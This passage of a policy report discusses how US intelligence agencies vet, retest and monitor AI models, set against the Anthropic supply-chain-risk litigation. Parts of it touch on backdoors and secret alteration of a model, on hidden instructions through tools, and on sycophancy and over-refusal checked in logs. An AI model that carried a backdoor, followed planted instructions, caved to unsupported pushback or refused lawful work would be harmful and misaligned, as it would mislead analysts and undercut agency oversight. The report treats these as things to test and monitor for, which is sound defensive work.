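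For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contracts, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

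Intelligence agencies reportedly kept using the company's models in the meantime. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos a month after the designation and was still using it in August. Judge Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But a department can distrust a supplier and still need its product, and NSPM-11's waivers allow for that. It is unclear whether the NSA has a waiver.

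### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Agencies used to look for supply-chain risks mainly in poisoned data, altered files and hostile suppliers. The appeals ruling adds the vendor's terms of use. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something, so on that reading a company can be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any company whose contract openly limits what customers may do.

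The law in the San Francisco case is narrower. It refers to "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and Judge Lin concluded that it covers covert acts, not a public disagreement over contract terms. The different wording may partly explain why the rulings conflict.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An agency planning an operation needs to know in advance what its tools will refuse to do. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

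An agency can settle part of this argument by testing the model on several hundred lawful tasks from its planned work, including some close to the vendor's limits, and counting the refusals. This would show which limits are built into the model and which are only in the contract. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use were only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them.

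Testing is less useful for ruling out the risk the government later relied on, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. As the research on backdoors shows, a clean scan of a large model is weak evidence that nobody has hidden anything in it, whichever vendor made it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its main reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it distrusted the company.

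The ruling could also make vendors less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and agencies need that information from suppliers. Agencies should make clear that a company can report a weakness without reserving a right to forbid the use. Otherwise, a vendor that fears a designation may keep quiet about its model's weaknesses.

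### When to test again

An approval should list the changes that end it or limit it until someone has tested the system again.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any of its behaviour may differ | Every test, including the backdoor scan if the agency has the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The model may learn errors, secrets or a backdoor | The scan, and tests for fabrication and leaks |
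| New documents | Some may be outdated, forged or open to the wrong people | Tests of retrieval, deception and permissions |
| New tools | A bad answer can become a bad action | Tests with hidden instructions, in isolation |
| New mission | An acceptable error rate may become too high | Trials with users, with a new passing score |
| New instructions or filters | The model may refuse or agree more often | Tests of refusals and pushback |
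| Serious incident | The same cause may affect other uses | Tests for the suspected cause, wherever the agency uses the model |

Repeating the full vetting after each small change would take so long that staff might stop reporting changes. An agency could instead run a short automated test after each change and repeat the rest only if the scores move by more than the margin of error.

### What to monitor

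On a classified network, the agency largely has to do the monitoring itself. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Its national security version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but the company can't read the scores, and the software can't intervene. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it.

The essay in The Cipher Brief recommends keeping logs, looking for drift in performance, reviewing outputs and watching who has access. It also recommends setting clear thresholds for pausing, updating, restricting or removing a tool. Without thresholds agreed in advance, managers may keep explaining away bad results from a tool they have come to depend on.

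For example, reviewers might check 100 randomly chosen citations each week from a model that invented 2% of its citations in testing. They could agree to investigate if they find six or more invented citations that week. If the rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year. If the rate rose to 6%, they would have about a 56% chance of noticing in the first week and 81% within two. Detecting a smaller rise, say to 3%, would need a larger sample.

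The agency should also test the system every week with the same questions and documents. If the scores fall, somebody has probably changed the model, its settings or the software around it. If the scores hold steady but the sampled citations get worse, the cause is more likely a change in the agency's live documents or in the questions analysts ask, so even an unchanged model can need close monitoring.

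Reviewers can also check the logs for sycophancy by looking for conversations in which the model changed its conclusion after an analyst objected without offering new evidence. They can then check a sample to see which answer was right. The logs also record what each analyst has been investigating, so the agency has to restrict who can read them.

### Who checks the agencies

Inspectors general are the agencies' internal watchdogs. The intelligence community as a whole has one, and so do the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies. They can demand records, interview staff and audit a programme. For an AI tool, an inspector general could ask for the tests used to approve it, rerun some of them and compare the results with how the tool has performed in use. Much of the audit would probably be classified.

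The House and Senate intelligence committees have clearances, control budgets and can require agencies to report to them. By law, agencies must keep them fully informed of intelligence activities. Getting information directly from vendors may now be harder. Crowell & Moring reported that on 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to immediately tell the White House and the agencies they work for about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. A committee that wants a vendor's correspondence about a failed test might therefore have to get it from the agency that bought the model.

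The Anthropic case shows how these checks can fail. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under the law at issue in the San Francisco case. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, made the assessment instead. The Pentagon said a reorganisation had given his office the job. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work, but Judge Lin found no such discussion in any of the six notices Hegseth sent. She rejected the Pentagon's argument that any procedural errors were harmless.

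Outside auditors are due to start checking the companies. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before the standards exist. The auditors will presumably look at how each company manages its own risks rather than whether an intelligence agency chose the right model for a job. An agency could still require access to the auditor's findings in its contract.
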